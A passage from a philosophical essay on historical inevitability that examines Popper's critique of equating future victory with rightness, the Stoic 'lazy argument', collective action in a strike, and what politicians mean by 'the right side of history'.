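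Impersonal causes can excuse a person, but only if they left her no alternative. If frost has killed a farmer's crop, she isn't to blame for missing a payment, and if every employer in a region has closed, its unemployed aren't lazy. Berlin accepted that the social sciences had shown human choice to be narrower than people used to think. So a historian who describes such causes isn't necessarily making excuses for anyone.

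The official's excuse also fits badly with the appeal used to recruit him. Telling a comrade "History demands it" is a way of asking him to choose, which would be pointless if he had no choice. It is unfair for a revolutionary to tell a comrade that everything depends on him and later deny that anything did.

### What will win and what is right

Hegel admits that a great man may deserve moral criticism for the way he treats others, but adds that such a mighty figure must trample "many an innocent flower" on his way. From there it is easy to conclude that whoever is going to win is in the right. Karl Popper criticised this idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought we readily see through the claim that might is right, but are less suspicious of the claim that future might is right. Even if we could foresee which morality will prevail, we would still have to make a moral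 decision about whether to accept it.

In the summer of 1940, many intelligent people believed that Germany had won the war and would dominate Europe for generations. Some of them collaborated partly because they wanted a place in the new order. Their prediction turned out to be wrong, but collaborating would have been wrong even if Germany had won, because they were helping murderers.

Someone might defend the idea by saying that better systems tend to win because they are better. Hegel, as Baumann reads him, thinks that incoherent societies collapse, and Cohen thinks that the most productive system survives. Victory would then be a sign of merit, much as Moore thought Spencer might be treating evolution as a sign of goodness. How reliable the sign is depends on how closely winning is linked to merit. A system might win because it makes people richer or because it makes better artillery,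 so we would have to look at the winning system to know whether it was better.

Popper believed that Marx's condemnation of capitalism was fundamentally moral, provoked by what was happening to workers and their children, and not simply worship of the future. If so, Marx would have had good reason to oppose capitalism even if it were going to last forever.

### Working for what is bound to happen

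Some people believe that a revolution is inevitable and work for it anyway. If it is coming whatever they do, their efforts seem wasted. Ancient philosophers knew this as the lazy argument. In their example, a sick man reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and that if he is fated to die, a doctor won't help, so he doesn't call one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

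Cohen gives a similar answer in a footnote that Jacobin quotes. If the socialist revolution is inevitable, Cohen says, it is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do". We often predict free choices in this way. When a theatre fills with smoke, the audience is certain to leave, but nobody in the audience thinks they can therefore stay seated.

This shows that people in general can't sit back. It is less clear that any particular person has a reason to act, because the revolution isn't like the theatre, where each person saves herself by leaving. Suppose a strike at a shipyard with 1,000 workers will succeed if at least 500 join, and that each worker independently has a 60% chance of joining. About 600 will join, give or take a few dozen, and the chance of failure is less than one in a billion. But one worker's decision matters only if exactly 499 of the other 999 join,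 which also has a chance of less than one in a billion. The strike is practically certain to succeed because of what the workers will do, yet any one of them could stay at home without affecting the outcome.

If they all reasoned like this, there would be no strike. Wolff notes that critics raised this kind of problem against Cohen's theory. It isn't obvious that rational people are bound to do something when each would be better off leaving it to the others.

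The worker may still have a reason to join. The strikers are giving up their wages for a rise that she will get too, and it would be unfair to let them do that for her while she keeps her own. That is a good reason, but it comes from what she owes her colleagues, and the near certainty of success doesn't add to it. Similarly, if Kant's marriage tables predict 10,000 weddings this year and there have been 9,999 by New Year's Eve, the shortfall gives no couple a reason to marry by midnight.

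Effort can also matter when a change is certain whatever any of us does, because we may affect when it comes and what it costs. Marx says in the preface to *Capital* (1867) that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten and ease the birth pangs. Match factories once used white phosphorus, which rotted the jaws of the people who worked with it. Suppose that a ban is certain to come sooner or later, that 40 workers a year will die until it does, and that a campaign would bring it forward by a year. If *d* is the number of deaths a year, *t* the number of years gained and *c* the number of lives the campaign itself costs, the campaign saves

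*dt* − *c*

lives. If nobody dies in the campaign, that is 40, which is an excellent reason to join it. If it would lead to riots in which 60 people died, the result is −20, and the campaigners should find another way or wait.

Suppose instead that a dictatorship is certain to come and will execute 40 people a year. Delaying it for a year saves 40 lives, again minus any harm done by resisting. This change is as certain as the ban was, and we have as strong a reason to delay it as we had to hasten the ban. In both cases the reason is the lives saved. The certainty of the change means only that we can't prevent it, which is useful to know if we would otherwise have wasted effort trying.

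This is awkward for a revolutionary who is willing to kill. Suppose a just society is bound to arrive by 2100, and an uprising that would kill 10,000 people could bring it about in 2090. The uprising would gain only ten years of justice, so he can't weigh the centuries after 2100 against the deaths. The surer he is that justice will come anyway, the less he can justify doing to hasten it. He can count those centuries if he says that justice will never come without the uprising, but then he can't call it inevitable.

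Believing that the outcome is settled may also discourage people from asking what it should be like. Jacobin describes how Cohen came to criticise the image of a new society growing in the womb of the old one. Parents don't design a baby, and Marxists who thought of socialism in the same way put too little work into deciding how its institutions would run. The people who later had to live under those institutions may have suffered as a result.

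### The right side of history

Few politicians now say that history demands anything, but many ask each other to be on the right side of it. Suppose a member of parliament is undecided about banning small cages for hens, and a colleague tells her that voting for the ban would put her on the right side of history. The colleague could mean at least three things.

He may be predicting that people will come to approve of the ban. If so, he could support the prediction with opinion polls, especially among the young. But later approval doesn't make a vote right, and it may not last. In the 1860s, members of the United States Congress voted to give civil rights to former slaves. Around 1910, the leading American historians of the period thought this policy had been a disastrous mistake. By 1970 most historians admired it. If being on the right side of history means having the approval of later generations,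 the congressmen were on the wrong side in 1910 and on the right side by 1970, though their votes hadn't changed.

A more promising reading is that later generations will be better judges than we are. They may know more about what hens can feel, and people who have never eaten cheap eggs from caged hens will have less motive to excuse the cages. Their approval would then be evidence, as the mushroom picker's choice of slope is. Suppose that 80% of good reforms win lasting approval and only 40% of bad ones do. Learning that the ban will win lasting approval would double the odds that it is good. But people also tend to approve of whatever they grew up with. If bad reforms won approval as often as good ones once they were law, the ban's future approval would give her no evidence about whether it is good.

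She also has to rely on her colleague's guess about what they will think. If he can say what they will have discovered, for example that caged hens are in pain for much of their lives, she can consider the evidence for it now. If he can't, she should wonder how he knows they will agree with him.

Or he may mean only that the cages are cruel and she ought to vote against them, in which case he should say so. Then she can ask him how much the hens suffer and how the ban would affect the price of food, and he can answer. Talk of history makes this conversation harder because it suggests that the matter is already settled and that her only choice is whether to be embarrassed by her vote later.

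She might care about that embarrassment, and it isn't foolish to want her grandchildren to think well of her. Kant ends his essay with a similar thought. He expects later generations to remember governments mainly for how they helped or hindered a peaceful union of states, and he hopes that rulers who want lasting fame will take note. Kant calls this a minor motive for writing such a history. Wanting to be remembered well seems a minor motive for voting too, and it would lead her astray if her grandchildren turned out crueller than she is.
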